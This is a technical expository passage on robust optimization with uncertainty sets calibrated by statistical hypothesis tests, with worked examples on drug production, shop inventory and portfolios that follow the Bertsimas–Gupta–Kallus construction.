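# Data-driven uncertainty sets calibrated by statistical hypothesis tests

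## Uncertainty sets, hypothesis tests and what a stated confidence covers

Robust optimization is a branch of operations research for decisions that depend on quantities not yet known, such as next month's demand or the return on a share. The analyst specifies the values the unknown quantity might take, then picks the decision with the best worst-case result across those values. The unknown quantity is called the uncertain parameter, u, and the set of values is called the uncertainty set, U. The field grew quickly from the late 1990s, and *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) surveys its uses in finance, statistics, machine learning and engineering.

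The answer depends heavily on how large U is. If the set is small, the plan can fail when the true value falls outside it, while a large set sacrifices performance for safety. Zhou and Zhu (2025) note in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* that practitioners often pick the size ad hoc and end up with too little protection or overly conservative decisions. Statistical methods can instead use data to choose the size, so that the set contains the truth with a stated probability. "The truth" can mean several things, and the size of the set depends on which is meant. It is hardest to define when no observation ever reveals the true value, as with a reward function, the numerical score that developers fit to human judgements of an AI system's outputs.

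### The size of the set in a small linear problem

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust linear Optimization*, describe a hypothetical company that buys raw materials, extracts an active agent from them and makes two drugs. The company has only an estimate of how much agent each raw material contains. A handout from the business school HEC Montréal gives the robust plan when the estimate may be off by 0.5% for the first material and by 2% for the second. Under this plan, the company buys 878 kg of the first material and none of the second, makes 17,467 packs of the first drug, and has a guaranteed profit of $8,295. That is 6% less than the profit calculated for a plan that treats the estimates as exact.

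Since the robust plan uses one material and one drug, a version with only those two is enough to show how the set works. A kilogram of raw material costs $100 and contains u grams of agent, where the estimate of u is 0.01. A thousand packs need 0.5 grams, cost $700 to make and sell for $6,200, and the company has $100,000 to spend. If it buys r kilograms and makes d thousand packs, it needs enough agent to fill them:

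u·r ≥ 0.5·d

The uncertainty set U contains every value within a fraction ρ of the estimate. A robust constraint must hold for every value in U. Here it is hardest to satisfy at the lowest value, so the company needs 0.01·(1 − ρ)·r ≥ 0.5·d. Spending the whole budget then gives d = 100,000 / (5,000/(1 − ρ) + 700), with a profit of 6,200·d − 100,000.

| Error allowed for (ρ) | Packs made | Guaranteed profit (dollars) |
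|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,544 | 8,772 |
| 0.5% | 17,467 | 8,295 |
| 2% | 17,235 | 6,859 |
| 5% | 16,770 | 3,972 |
| 9.1% | 16,129 | 0 |

Output hardly changes down the table as ρ rises, but margins are thin, so profit more than halves by ρ = 5%. Beyond 9.1%, the best robust plan is to make nothing. But a company that plans for only a 2% shortfall runs out of agent if the true content is 3% below the estimate.

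The same trade-off appears with real data. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis took 300 monthly returns on ten stock and bond indices and looked for portfolios with a high expected return and a low probability of losing money. They tried three shapes of uncertainty set at 200 sizes each. As a rough rule, a bigger set lowered both the expected return and the probability of loss. Solving the problem exactly, treating the historical returns as the known distribution, cut the loss probability by at most 2–3% compared with the robust portfolios. It took about 5.2 hours for eight portfolios, while all 600 robust ones took less than ten minutes. When they shifted each return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust approach beat the exact solution in every case. This was a single random trial, though they describe the result as typical.

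Before analysts used data to size the uncertainty set U, they assumed that each coefficient varies around its estimate within known bounds, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, an ellipsoid of radius Ω keeps the probability of violating a linear constraint below e^(−Ω²/2), so a radius of about 2.45 gives a 5% bound without any data.

### From a test to a confidence region

Now suppose the company assays 25 lots of raw material and finds a mean content of 10.0 milligrams per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 0.25. How far from 10.0 could the true mean be?

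A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, a claim about the distribution behind the data. The analyst computes one number, the statistic T, from the data and H₀, and rejects H₀ if T is above a threshold Γ. The analyst sets Γ so that the probability of rejecting H₀ when it is true is at most α, the level of the test.

In Student's t-test, H₀ is the claim that the mean equals some number μ₀. The statistic is

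T = √N · |sample mean − μ₀| / sample standard deviation

and the threshold is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. For 25 lots and α = 5% that threshold is 2.064. Take the claim that the mean is 10.2. Then T = 5 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 4, and the analyst rejects it. For the claim that the mean is 9.95, T is 1 and the claim survives. There is no need to try the candidates one at a time, because T stays at or below 2.064 exactly when μ₀ lies within 2.064 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.103 of the sample mean. The surviving claims therefore run from 9.897 to 10.103.

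That interval is the confidence region of the test, the set of all hypotheses that the test at level α would not reject, given the data. It contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, because the true mean is left out only when the test wrongly rejects it, which happens with probability at most α. This probability describes the procedure that produces the interval. *Confidence sets and p-values*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bath, separates the confidence procedure, which is random because the data are, from the confidence set computed from one particular sample. The interval the company computed, 9.897 to 10.103, is fixed and either contains the true mean or does not.

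Textbooks usually present the correspondence for intervals. In NIST's *What is the relationship between a test and a confidence interval?*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, an inspector tests whether the lines on a photomask have a mean width of 500 micrometers, and rejects that figure if and only if 500 lies outside the usual confidence interval around the sample mean. The University of Toronto's *Connection Between Confidence Intervals and Testing* gives the same algebra for the t-test. But the correspondence is general and runs in both directions. Any procedure that turns data into a region containing the truth with probability at least 1 − α also defines a test, which rejects μ₀ if it falls outside the region. If μ₀ is true, this happens with probability at most α, so the test is valid at level α and the region is its confidence region.

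Building uncertainty sets from hypothesis tests therefore excludes no set with a valid coverage guarantee, where coverage is the probability that the set contains what it is meant to contain. It also means that being the confidence region of a test does not by itself make a set good. The University of Bath notes give, for any chosen value, a valid 95% procedure whose regions contain that value whatever the data. This procedure has the required coverage but is useless for testing that value. At the same α, the quality of a set depends on the choice of test.

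Whether a test achieves its stated level also depends on its assumptions. The t-test has its exact level when the data are Gaussian. Many other tests reach their level only as the sample grows, and their actual coverage in finite samples is usually somewhat below the nominal level. For tests without a tabulated threshold, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, propose estimating one with the bootstrap. This involves resampling the data with replacement, 10,000 times in their experiments, and recomputing the statistic each time to obtain the threshold. They acknowledge that this is strictly valid only for large N, but argue from practical experience that it is accurate even with samples as small as 100. That is a reasonable working position, but a guarantee based on an approximate threshold is weaker than one based on an exact threshold.

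### A parameter, a distribution or the next draw

Should the company now plan for an error of about 1%, since that is the half-width of its interval? It depends on what goes into the vat. If the company blends a great many lots, the content of the blend will be close to the mean, and the interval for the mean is about the right set. If all the material comes from one lot, the content of that lot enters the constraint, and lots differ. The 95% interval for a single new lot is

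10.0 ± 2.064 × 0.25 × √(1 + 1/25), or 10.0 ± 0.526.

Planning for the mean leaves a guaranteed profit of $7,786, while planning for the next lot leaves $3,719. Both 95% intervals are correct, but they cover different things. The interval for the mean is meant to contain a fixed number that nobody observes directly, while the interval for the next lot is meant to contain a random quantity that the company will observe when the lot arrives.

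An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions, rather than values of u, built to contain the unknown distribution. One classical version uses a band around the empirical cumulative curve, which gives the share of the N assayed lots at or below each content level. The band extends √(ln(2/α)/(2N)) above and below this curve and contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − α. The ambiguity set consists of all distributions whose cumulative curves fit inside the band.

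The three respond differently to more data. In the table, the number of lots grows while the sample mean stays at 10.0, the standard deviation at 0.25 and α at 5%.

| Lots assayed | Mean content (mg/kg) | Cumulative curve (probability) | Next lot (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.103 | ±0.272 | ±0.526 |
| 100 | ±0.050 | ±0.136 | ±0.499 |
| 10,000 | ±0.005 | ±0.014 | ±0.490 |

The regions for the mean and for the distribution shrink with the square root of the sample size, each to a single point in the limit. The interval for the next lot stops shrinking at 0.49, because the "1" under the square root represents variation between lots, which more assays cannot remove. Similarly, a million rolls of a die give a very precise estimate of its average, but the next roll can still be anything from one to six.

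An uncertainty set for a future draw does not shrink below a certain size, so an analyst whose set stops shrinking has not made a mistake. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus construct sets for an uncertain parameter u from the confidence region of a hypothesis test. When u has finitely many possible values, their sets shrink as the sample size N grows, but the limit is still larger than a single point. If a set for an uncertain parameter does shrink to a point, either the parameter was fixed all along or the set no longer protects against its variation.

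### Two probabilities

A set for future draws, sized from a sample, can go wrong in two ways. The sample may have been unrepresentative, so that the set is too small. Or the set may be perfectly good and the next draw happens to be one of the rare ones that break the constraint. The accepted probability of a misleading sample is the sample risk α. The accepted probability that a future draw breaks the constraint is the violation level ε. The guarantee nests one inside the other:

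with probability at least 1 − α over samples, the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − ε over future draws.

If a thousand companies each apply a method with α = ε = 5% to their own 25 assays, on average at least 950 of them will get a plan that fails on no more than one lot in twenty. The rest may get a plan that fails more often, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much more often. No company can tell from its own data which group it is in. The overall chance that a company's plan fails on its next lot is therefore at most α + (1 − α)·ε, here 9.75%.

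The interval for the next lot in the previous table has only one probability, averaged over both samples and draws. Treating the two separately lowers the guaranteed profit. Only a low content hurts the company, so it needs only a lower limit. With a limit 4.4% below the estimate, the next lot has an average probability of 5% of falling below the limit, and the guaranteed profit is $4,588. If the company wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of all future lots fall below the limit, it has to set the limit 5.7% below the estimate, and the guaranteed profit drops to $3,266.

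The two probabilities also differ a great deal in how much data they need. Suppose the company drops the Gaussian assumption and plans for the lowest content among the N lots it has assayed. The true violation probability is above ε only if all N lots missed the worst ε share of the distribution, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = α = 5% the company needs 59 lots. Cutting α to one in a million raises this to 270. Cutting ε to 1% instead, with α still at 5%, takes 299 lots. So a fifty-thousandfold reduction in the sample risk costs less data than a fivefold reduction in the violation level. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) has the general version, in which N must be large enough that

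Σ (m = 0 to q − 1) C(N, m) · ε^m · (1 − ε)^(N−m) ≤ α

for an integer q that depends on the problem; the rule of the lowest lot is the case q = 1.

Methods that use the band around the whole cumulative curve need more observations, because the band must hold at every point of the curve at once, while the rule of the lowest lot needs only a single point. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the smallest tail share that a held-out sample of N observations can certify is the width of that band, √(ln(2/α)/(2N)). With α = 5%, certifying a tail of 5% takes 738 observations, and certifying a tail of 1% takes 18,445.

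All of these figures depend on the assays and the future lots being independent draws from one distribution. If the company changes supplier, neither α nor ε applies to the new material, and a larger sample from the old supplier would not change that.

### Support function, Value at Risk and Conditional Value at Risk

A constraint can hold with probability 1 − ε even if U contains the next draw with a lower probability, because a draw outside U may still satisfy the constraint. A lot with an unusually high content of agent is one example. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus point out that requiring U to contain the next draw with probability 1 − ε is therefore unnecessary and often makes the set much too large. Finding exactly how large U has to be requires describing the set and the risk in terms that can be compared.

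The support function describes the set. For a direction v, it is the largest value that the linear function vᵀu takes on U:

δ*(v | U) = max { vᵀu : u in U }

The linear robust constraint uᵀx ≤ b for every u in U is equivalent to the single inequality δ*(x | U) ≤ b, where δ*(· | U) is the support function of U. This replaces an infinite number of constraints with one that a computer can handle. The support function also completely determines a closed convex set, so an analyst can specify the set by writing down a suitable support function.

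The Value at Risk describes the danger. If uᵀv is a loss, its Value at Risk at level ε is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε(v) = min { t : P(uᵀv ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ε }

A decision x satisfies uᵀx ≤ b with probability at least 1 − ε exactly when its Value at Risk, VaR_ε(x), is at most b. It satisfies the robust constraint exactly when the support function of U at x is at most b. If the support function is at least as large as the Value at Risk in every direction, every decision that satisfies the robust constraint therefore also has the probabilistic guarantee. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus prove this for all constraints that are concave in u, with U convex, closed and bounded. They also prove that if the support function is smaller than the Value at Risk in even one direction, the guarantee fails for some constraint.

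A set that only has to protect each linear constraint separately can be much smaller than one that has to contain u with the same probability. Suppose u has 100 independent standard normal components. A ball around the origin needs a radius of about 11.2 to contain u with probability 95%. But the Value at Risk of vᵀu at the 5% level is 1.645 times the length of v, which is the support function of a ball of radius 1.645. This smaller ball protects any single linear constraint at the 5% level, even though it almost never contains u.

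Value at Risk has a drawback as a blueprint for sets. Support functions are always convex and Value at Risk often is not, so there may be no set that matches it. The usual replacement is the Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst ε share of outcomes:

CVaR_ε(v) = min over t of { t + (1/ε) · E[max(uᵀv − t, 0)] }

For ten equally likely losses, 1 through 9 and 50, the Value at Risk at ε = 10% is 9 and the Conditional Value at Risk is 50. If the largest loss were 500, the Value at Risk would still be 9, but the Conditional Value at Risk would be 500. Conditional Value at Risk is convex and never smaller than Value at Risk, so a set built on it keeps the guarantee but is somewhat larger than necessary.

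Both measures require the distribution of u, which the analyst does not know. The analyst does have a confidence region, and the cautious course is to take the worst case over every distribution in it. The t-test does not work for this because its region, read as a set of distributions, contains every Gaussian distribution whose mean lies between 9.897 and 10.103, whatever its standard deviation. When ε is below one half, the Value at Risk of a Gaussian loss rises linearly with its standard deviation, so the worst case over the region is infinite, however many lots the company assays. A finite uncertainty set for the next draw requires a test that also constrains the spread of the distribution, or its whole shape.

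## From a hypothesis test to an uncertainty set: the χ² construction

Pearson's χ² test constrains the whole shape of a distribution if the uncertain parameter u has finitely many possible values that the analyst can list. This makes it the simplest test for building an uncertainty set for the next draw. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* by Bertsimas and colleagues, submitted in 2013 and published in 2018, uses it as the first case of a general recipe. Other researchers had already used tests for particular problems, such as the χ² test for an inventory problem and the t-test for the mean and covariance of asset returns. The recipe covers all of these and also works for parameters with a continuous range.

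### The three steps

The analyst fixes the sample risk α and the violation level ε before looking at the data, and then takes three steps.

1. Take the confidence region of a test at level α, read as a set of distributions.
2. Find a function g(v) that is at least as large as the Value at Risk, VaR_ε(v), under every distribution in the region and in every direction v. The function has to be convex, and doubling v has to double it.
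3. Let the uncertainty set U be the set whose support function is g:

U = { u : vᵀu ≤ g(v) for every v }

The third step always succeeds, because a finite convex function that scales with v is the support function of exactly one closed, bounded convex set. Each direction v defines a half-space, g(v) fixes the position of its boundary, and U is the intersection of all these half-spaces. The test and the function g therefore determine both the shape and the size of U, so the analyst doesn't choose a box or an ellipsoid and then look for the right size.

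Step 2 takes most of the work. The worst-case Value at Risk is usually not convex, so g has to lie above it, and the gap between them makes U larger than necessary.

*Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (2023) starts step 1 from credible intervals for the distribution's parameters instead of a test, and keeps the other two steps. The probability attached to a credible interval is how strongly the analyst should believe, given a prior and the data, that the interval contains the true parameter. This can differ from the share of samples in which the interval contains the true parameter, so α can mean something different here than it does with a test.

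### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a plan x satisfies the robust constraint f(u, x) ≤ 0 for every u in U, where f is concave in u. Let B be the set of values of u with f(u, x) > 0. The next draw of u should land in B with probability at most ε.

Concavity makes B convex: if f is positive at two values, it is positive everywhere on the line between them. B and U have no value in common, because x satisfies the constraint on all of U. Whenever two convex sets have no point in common, some plane separates them. So there is a direction v in which every bad value lies beyond the edge of U:

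vᵀu > δ*(v | U) for every u in B

The support function δ*(v | U) equals g(v), which is at least VaR_ε(v). By the definition of Value at Risk, vᵀu exceeds VaR_ε(v) with probability at most ε. B lies in the region where vᵀu > VaR_ε(v), so B also has probability at most ε.

This is the first theorem of Bertsimas and colleagues, who prove it with conjugate functions instead of a separating plane. For the converse, suppose the support function is below the Value at Risk in some direction v. Then the linear constraint vᵀu ≤ δ*(v | U) holds on all of U but fails with probability above ε.

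Their second theorem covers sets built from data. The confidence region contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, the true Value at Risk is at most the worst case over the region, which is at most g, and the argument above applies.

The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, as the test's level α requires, and that the next draw comes from the same distribution. Demand with a trend or seasonality violates both assumptions.

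The guarantee holds even though the company chooses x after seeing the data, because whether the region contains the true distribution does not depend on x. If the region does contain it, the guarantee applies simultaneously to every plan that satisfies the robust constraint. The company can therefore search through as many plans as it likes with the same data that produced the set. It would lose this guarantee if it instead picked the cheapest of a thousand plans that would rarely have failed on past data, because the chosen plan's good record would be partly due to luck.

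### Protection against values outside the set

The ball of radius 1.645 for 100 normal components almost never contains the next draw. The proof never uses the probability that the set contains the next draw, so that probability can even be zero.

Seven independent quantities, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, have 128 possible combinations, all at distance √7 ≈ 2.65 from the origin. The ellipsoid bound for independent, bounded errors implies that a ball of radius 2.45 centered at the origin protects any linear constraint at the 5% level, even though the ball contains none of these combinations. This is possible because a linear constraint fails only on one side of a plane. For example, the requirement that the seven quantities sum to at most 6.48 just holds on the whole ball, and it fails only when all seven equal +1, which has a probability of 0.8%.

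The same ball shows why concavity is needed. The requirement that u have length at most 2.5 holds everywhere in the ball but fails for all 128 combinations. The function is convex in u, and the values that violate the requirement surround the ball, so no plane can separate them from it. Practical cases are usually milder, such as a requirement that demand stay within five units of a forecast. Demand can violate this by being too high or too low, so the analyst has to write it as two constraints and divide ε between them.

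### The χ² set for a finite list of values

Let the possible values of u be a₁, …, aₙ, and let p̂ᵢ be the share of the N observations equal to aᵢ. Pearson's test takes a candidate distribution p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and rejects it if the weighted squared differences from the observed shares are too large. The distributions that survive are those with

Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ ≤ χ²(n − 1, 1 − α) / N

where χ²(n − 1, 1 − α) is the 1 − α quantile of the χ² distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This completes step 1.

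For step 2, Bertsimas and colleagues use the Conditional Value at Risk as the convex upper bound. With finitely many values it has a second form that makes the rest easy:

CVaR_ε(v) = max { Σ qᵢ·vᵀaᵢ : q is a distribution with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/ε for every i }

An adversary who wants to maximize the average loss can change the probabilities but cannot multiply any of them by more than 1/ε. The adversary therefore puts all the weight on the worst ε share of outcomes, and the maximum is the average loss in that share.

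Now take the worst case over all surviving distributions p as well. The result is the maximum of vᵀu over every point u = Σ qᵢaᵢ that some permitted p and q can produce, and that is a support function by definition. Step 3 therefore needs no further calculation:

U = { Σ qᵢaᵢ : q is a distribution, qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/ε for every i, and p survives the test }

The sample risk α enters this formula only through p, and the violation level ε only through the factor 1/ε. As N grows, p converges to the true shares but 1/ε stays fixed, so the set does not shrink to a point.

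Computing the support function means solving a minimization problem with one small second-order cone constraint for each possible value, which standard solvers handle well. The number of possible values has to be small, though, and ten quantities with five levels each already have almost ten million combinations.

### A shop with three levels of demand

A shop sells a product with a daily demand of 10, 20 or 50 units. In its records, the shares of these levels are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The shop wants enough stock to meet the day's demand, with α = ε = 0.1. The three levels give two degrees of freedom, so the threshold is 4.605.

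In one dimension U is an interval, and only its upper end matters for stock. To find it, put as much weight q as possible on a demand of 50. This weight is at most ten times the share p of such days, so the question is how large p can be without the test rejecting it. The other two shares do least damage if they shrink in proportion, and the condition then reduces to

(p − 0.05)² / (p·(1 − p)) ≤ 4.605 / N

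With N = 100 days, the largest plausible share is about 0.120. Ten times this is more than 1, so q can put all its weight on 50. It can also put all its weight on 10, because demand is 10 on far more than one day in ten. The set is therefore [10, 50], so the 100 days of records do not narrow the range of possible demand.

With N = 1,000 days, the largest plausible share falls to 0.067. At most 0.670 of the weight can go on 50, and the remaining 0.330 goes on 20:

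0.670 × 50 + 0.330 × 20 = 40.1

The set is now about [10, 40.1]. If the observed shares are the true ones, the weight on 50 falls to one half in the limit, and the set becomes [10, 35].

Bertsimas and colleagues show the same pattern in two dimensions, with a distribution on the eight corners of an octagon and α = ε = 10%. Without data, the only safe set is the whole octagon. The χ² set is still the whole octagon when the sample is small, but it shrinks considerably as N increases.

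They contrast this with the scenario method of Campi and Garatti, which requires the constraint to hold at every value observed so far. Planning for the lowest content among the assayed lots is a rule of this kind. Under this method, the shop would plan for 20 units until the first day with a demand of 50, and for 50 units from then on. For a linear constraint, the scenario set can only grow as data come in, until it covers everything that can happen. The method's advantage is that it doesn't require concavity in u or a list of possible values.

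Bertsimas and colleagues state that the guarantee for the χ² set holds with probability 1 − α at any sample size, but the threshold of 4.605 comes from a large-sample approximation, so the guarantee is less exact when N is small. The usual textbook rule requires an expected count of at least five in every category, and a category with a 5% share has an expected count of exactly five over 100 days. A shop with a shorter record should compute the threshold by simulation.

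### Why the set reaches 40 when the Value at Risk is 20

Demand exceeds 20 on only 5% of days, so the true Value at Risk at the 10% level is 20, and a stock of 20 already meets the shop's requirement. A stock of 40 runs out on the same days, those with a demand of 50. The extra 20 units only reduce the shortfall on those days from 30 units to 10, which the shop doesn't require.

About 5 of the 20 extra units come from sampling error and disappear with more data. The other 15 are the difference between the Conditional Value at Risk, which is 35, and the Value at Risk, and they remain however much data is collected.

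For a single demand, the shop could avoid this drawback. In one dimension the Value at Risk is convex whenever ε is below one half, so the worst-case Value at Risk can serve as g in step 2. The set is then [10, 50] for up to 165 days of records. From day 166, the largest plausible share of high-demand days is below 10%, and the set shrinks directly to [10, 20]. A test of that share alone would give [10, 20] with the first hundred days, because 5 high-demand days in 100 are enough to reject any share of 10% or more at level α.

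With several uncertain quantities, this shortcut can break the guarantee. Suppose three products have independent demands, each with the distribution above, and share one warehouse. Each has a Value at Risk of 20, but a warehouse planned for the sum, 60, is too small whenever at least one product has a demand of 50, which happens on 14.3% of days. The Value at Risk of the total is 70, more than the sum of the separate values. This cannot happen with a convex g. The property at issue is subadditivity, which means that the risk of a sum is never larger than the sum of the risks. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists it among the properties that the Conditional Value at Risk has and the Value at Risk lacks. For the warehouse, the Conditional Value at Risk of the total is 83.2, which is safe but again more than necessary.

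How much of this excess a better convex bound could remove depends on the structure of the problem. A chance constraint requires that a constraint hold with a given probability. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) constructs a general class of convex approximations that are conservative, meaning that every solution of the approximate problem also satisfies the original one. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) cites it for the result that the Conditional Value at Risk is the tightest convex conservative approximation of a single chance constraint. This result applies to rules that treat every loss distribution alike. A tighter bound is still possible in special cases, as the shop with one product shows, but with many products and no special structure the Conditional Value at Risk is a sensible default.

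### The G-test set

The G-test compares the same two sets of shares by their relative entropy. A candidate p survives if

Σ p̂ᵢ·ln(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ χ²(n − 1, 1 − α) / (2N)

Everything after step 1 stays the same. For the shop, the two tests give these results:

| Days of records | Largest share of 50s, χ² | Upper end of set, χ² | Largest share of 50s, G | Upper end of set, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.120 | 50 | 0.111 | 50 |
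| 200 | 0.094 | 48.3 | 0.090 | 47.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 40.1 | 0.066 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 36.5 | 0.055 | 36.4 |
| Limit | 0.050 | 35 | 0.050 | 35 |

The G-test set is slightly smaller here, but by 1,000 days the difference no longer matters. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend the χ² set for large N because the G-test set leads to exponential cone constraints, which can be numerically difficult. In the version they submitted in 2013, they put the gap between the two statistics at order N⁻³. This looks too optimistic, because in the shop's case the gap falls a little less than thirtyfold for each tenfold increase in N, which is close to order N^(−3/2). Their recommendation still holds, since the gap shrinks faster than the thresholds, which fall only as 1/N.

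The tests differ more when a possible value has not yet occurred. Suppose the shop knows that a demand of 50 can happen but has not seen one in 100 days. The χ² test still allows it a share of up to 4.4% and the G-test up to 2.3%, so the upper ends are 33.2 and 26.8. Both sets allow for a demand of 50 only because the shop listed it as possible. Neither allows for a possible demand, such as 80, that the shop has not thought of.

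The G-test can do this because the observed shares come first in its formula. If the two arguments were exchanged, any distribution that gives probability to an unobserved value would be infinitely far from the data, and the test would always reject it. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, prove that putting the data first is also the least conservative choice in a related problem, where the ambiguity set has to bound an expected cost.

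### Several constraints at once

Most plans have to satisfy more than one uncertain constraint, and the company wants all m of them to hold together with probability 1 − ε. Merging them into one constraint, by requiring the largest of the m functions to be at most zero, generally breaks the proof. The largest of several concave functions is generally not concave, as with the two-sided limit on demand, and the proof then has no separating plane.

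The standard solution gives each constraint its own violation level εⱼ, with levels that add up to ε, and builds a separate set for each. This works because the probability that at least one constraint fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities (the union bound, or Bonferroni's inequality). The sample risk does not have to be divided this way if all the sets come from one confidence region, because they are all valid whenever that region contains the true distribution.

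*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* splits ε equally among the constraints and notes that the bound ignores dependence between them. This is expensive for the shop. Suppose each unit of demand requires a unit of stock, which costs $100, and a unit of staffing, which costs $10, and the shop wants both to suffice with probability 90%. With 1,000 days of records and 5% for each constraint, both sets extend to 50, and the plan costs $5,500. But both constraints fail on the same days, so 20 units of each would fall short on only 5% of days.

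Giving the entire 10% to either stock or staffing is cheaper than splitting it equally. If stock gets it all, the shop needs 40.1 units of stock and 50 of staffing, at a cost of about $4,510. If staffing gets it all, the cost is about $5,400. Because both extremes are cheaper than the equal split, a solver that makes small improvements from some starting split can end up at the wrong extreme. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) describes the same difficulty with a different kind of ambiguity set and calls optimization over all splits impractical. Bertsimas and colleagues can optimize the levels exactly in some special cases and approximate the best split numerically in the others. They report a significant benefit over equal levels in their experiments.

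The guarantee so far assumes that the company fixed the levels ε before seeing the data. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that if the company instead optimizes the levels, the joint guarantee can hold with probability "much less than" 1 − α.

If the confidence region depends on ε, the 90% confidence guarantee may not hold when ε is chosen by optimization. For example, the region from a test of a single quantile constrains only the 90th percentile of demand when ε = 10%, and only the 95th when ε = 5%. Each region excludes the true distribution in up to 10% of samples, but not always the same samples. Optimizing over ε favors levels at which the set looks small, which often happens because the sample was misleading at that level. If the regions for ten levels missed independently, each in 10% of samples, all ten would contain the true distribution in only 35% of samples. The misses overlap, so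 the figure is higher, but it is not guaranteed to reach 90%.

The χ² region avoids this problem because its formula contains the observed shares, N and α, but not ε, which appears only afterwards, in the factor 1/ε. With 1,000 days of records, a demand of 50 has a share of at most 0.067 in the region. This one bound gives the uncertainty set an upper end of 30.0 for ε = 20%, 40.1 for ε = 10% and 50 for ε = 5%. If the region contains the true distribution, all of these sets are valid together, and the shop may choose among them in any way, including by looking at the data. Bertsimas and colleagues prove this in their third theorem. If the region does not depend on ε, then with probability at least 1 − α the guarantee holds for every ε simultaneously, so it also holds for levels chosen by optimization. All but one of the sets in their paper meet this condition.

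Even the best split can leave the plan too cautious. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that this can happen even when the constraints are independent. The union bound itself is fairly tight in that case. If ten independent constraints each fail with probability 1%, at least one fails with probability 9.6%, and the bound gives 10%. The bound is much looser when one event breaks many constraints at once, as with the shop's stock and staffing. *From CVaR to Uncertainty Set* (2007) proposes a formulation for joint constraints that improves on splitting them into m separate ones. It builds on a classical worst-case bound for order statistics, which are the values of a group of random quantities ranked by size. The largest of these values determines whether any constraint fails.

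## How different tests shape the set: a ten-asset portfolio

The χ² set requires a short list of possible values, which asset returns and service times don't have. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore repeat the three-step construction with tests that also work for continuous quantities. Each test compares only certain features of a candidate distribution with the data, so the resulting set depends only on those features. For example, a test of means and covariances gives the same set for a symmetric return and a heavily skewed one if their means and covariances are the same.

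### Independent components

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a candidate distribution if its cumulative curve leaves the band around the empirical curve. Bertsimas and colleagues apply it to each of the d components of u separately, assuming the components are independent and each lies within known bounds. They run each test at level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/d), so that all d true curves lie inside their bands with probability at least 1 − α. For 500 observations of ten components and α = 10%, each test's level is 1.05%, and the band extends about 0.072 above and below the empirical curve.

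Step 2 needs a convex bound on the Value at Risk. For independent components, Nemirovski and Shapiro had proved that

VaR_ε(v) ≤ min over λ > 0 of { λ·ln(1/ε) + λ·Σ ln E[exp(vᵢuᵢ/λ)] }

If vᵢ is positive, high values of uᵢ are harmful, so the worst distribution within the bands moves 7.2% of the probability from the lowest observations to the known upper bound. If vᵢ is negative, it moves the same share from the highest observations to the lower bound. The known bounds therefore directly affect the size of the set, and a carelessly high upper bound on demand enlarges it even when the data look ordinary.

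Independence makes the set smaller by limiting how far the components can move together. Shifting a component away from the data adds relative entropy, and the total across all components cannot exceed ln(1/ε), which is 2.30 for ε = 10%. With 100 observations of two components, moving one to its upper bound adds about 2.0, and moving both adds about 4.0. The set can therefore reach the upper bound of either component but not both at once, so its corners are cut off.

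A second set for independent components replaces the band with limits on the mean and on two measures of spread, one for high values and one for low. Bertsimas and colleagues apply it to a queue, assuming that service times and gaps between arrivals are independent. They use 10,000 observations to bound the tenth customer's median waiting time, a problem that involves several constraints at once. The bound averaged 34.6 when the constraints had equal violation levels and 25.8 when the levels were optimized. A data-based version of Kingman's classical formula averaged 55.1.

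### Separate records for each component

Sometimes the observations of different components come from different times, or many values are missing, and the data reveal nothing about how the components move together. The set for this case is a box, and a test of a single quantile fixes each of its sides. In each component, the upper end is the s-th smallest observation, where s is the smallest k with

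Σ (j = k to N) C(N, j) · (1 − ε/d)^j · (ε/d)^(N−j) ≤ α/(2d)

The sum is the probability that at least k of the N observations fall below the 1 − ε/d quantile, in which case the k-th smallest does too. The lower end follows by symmetry.

Dividing ε by d and α by 2d increases the number of observations needed. With ten components and α = ε = 10%, each side of the box has to reach the 99% quantile with a sample risk of 0.5%, which takes at least 528 observations. With fewer observations, the box extends to the known bounds. With 2,000, its upper end for each component is the tenth-highest observed value.

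The box also allows every component to take its worst value at once. This is the cautious assumption when the dependence between components is unknown, but it gives an investor no reason to diversify. The box is the only set whose confidence region depends on ε, so its guarantee may not hold if the company optimizes the violation levels.

### Joint data: every combination, or only two moments

If each observation records all the components together, a test can compare combinations of them. The linear-convex-ordering test does this for every linear combination a and every cutoff b with ‖a‖₁ + |b| ≤ 1. It rejects a candidate distribution if, for any of these pairs,

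E[max(aᵀu − b, 0)] > sample average of max(aᵀu − b, 0) + Γ

If u is a vector of uncertain losses, then a is a portfolio, and the left side is the average amount by which its loss exceeds b. The confidence region therefore excludes any distribution under which some portfolio has much larger excess losses than in the data. A second condition rejects distributions that are less spread out than the data.

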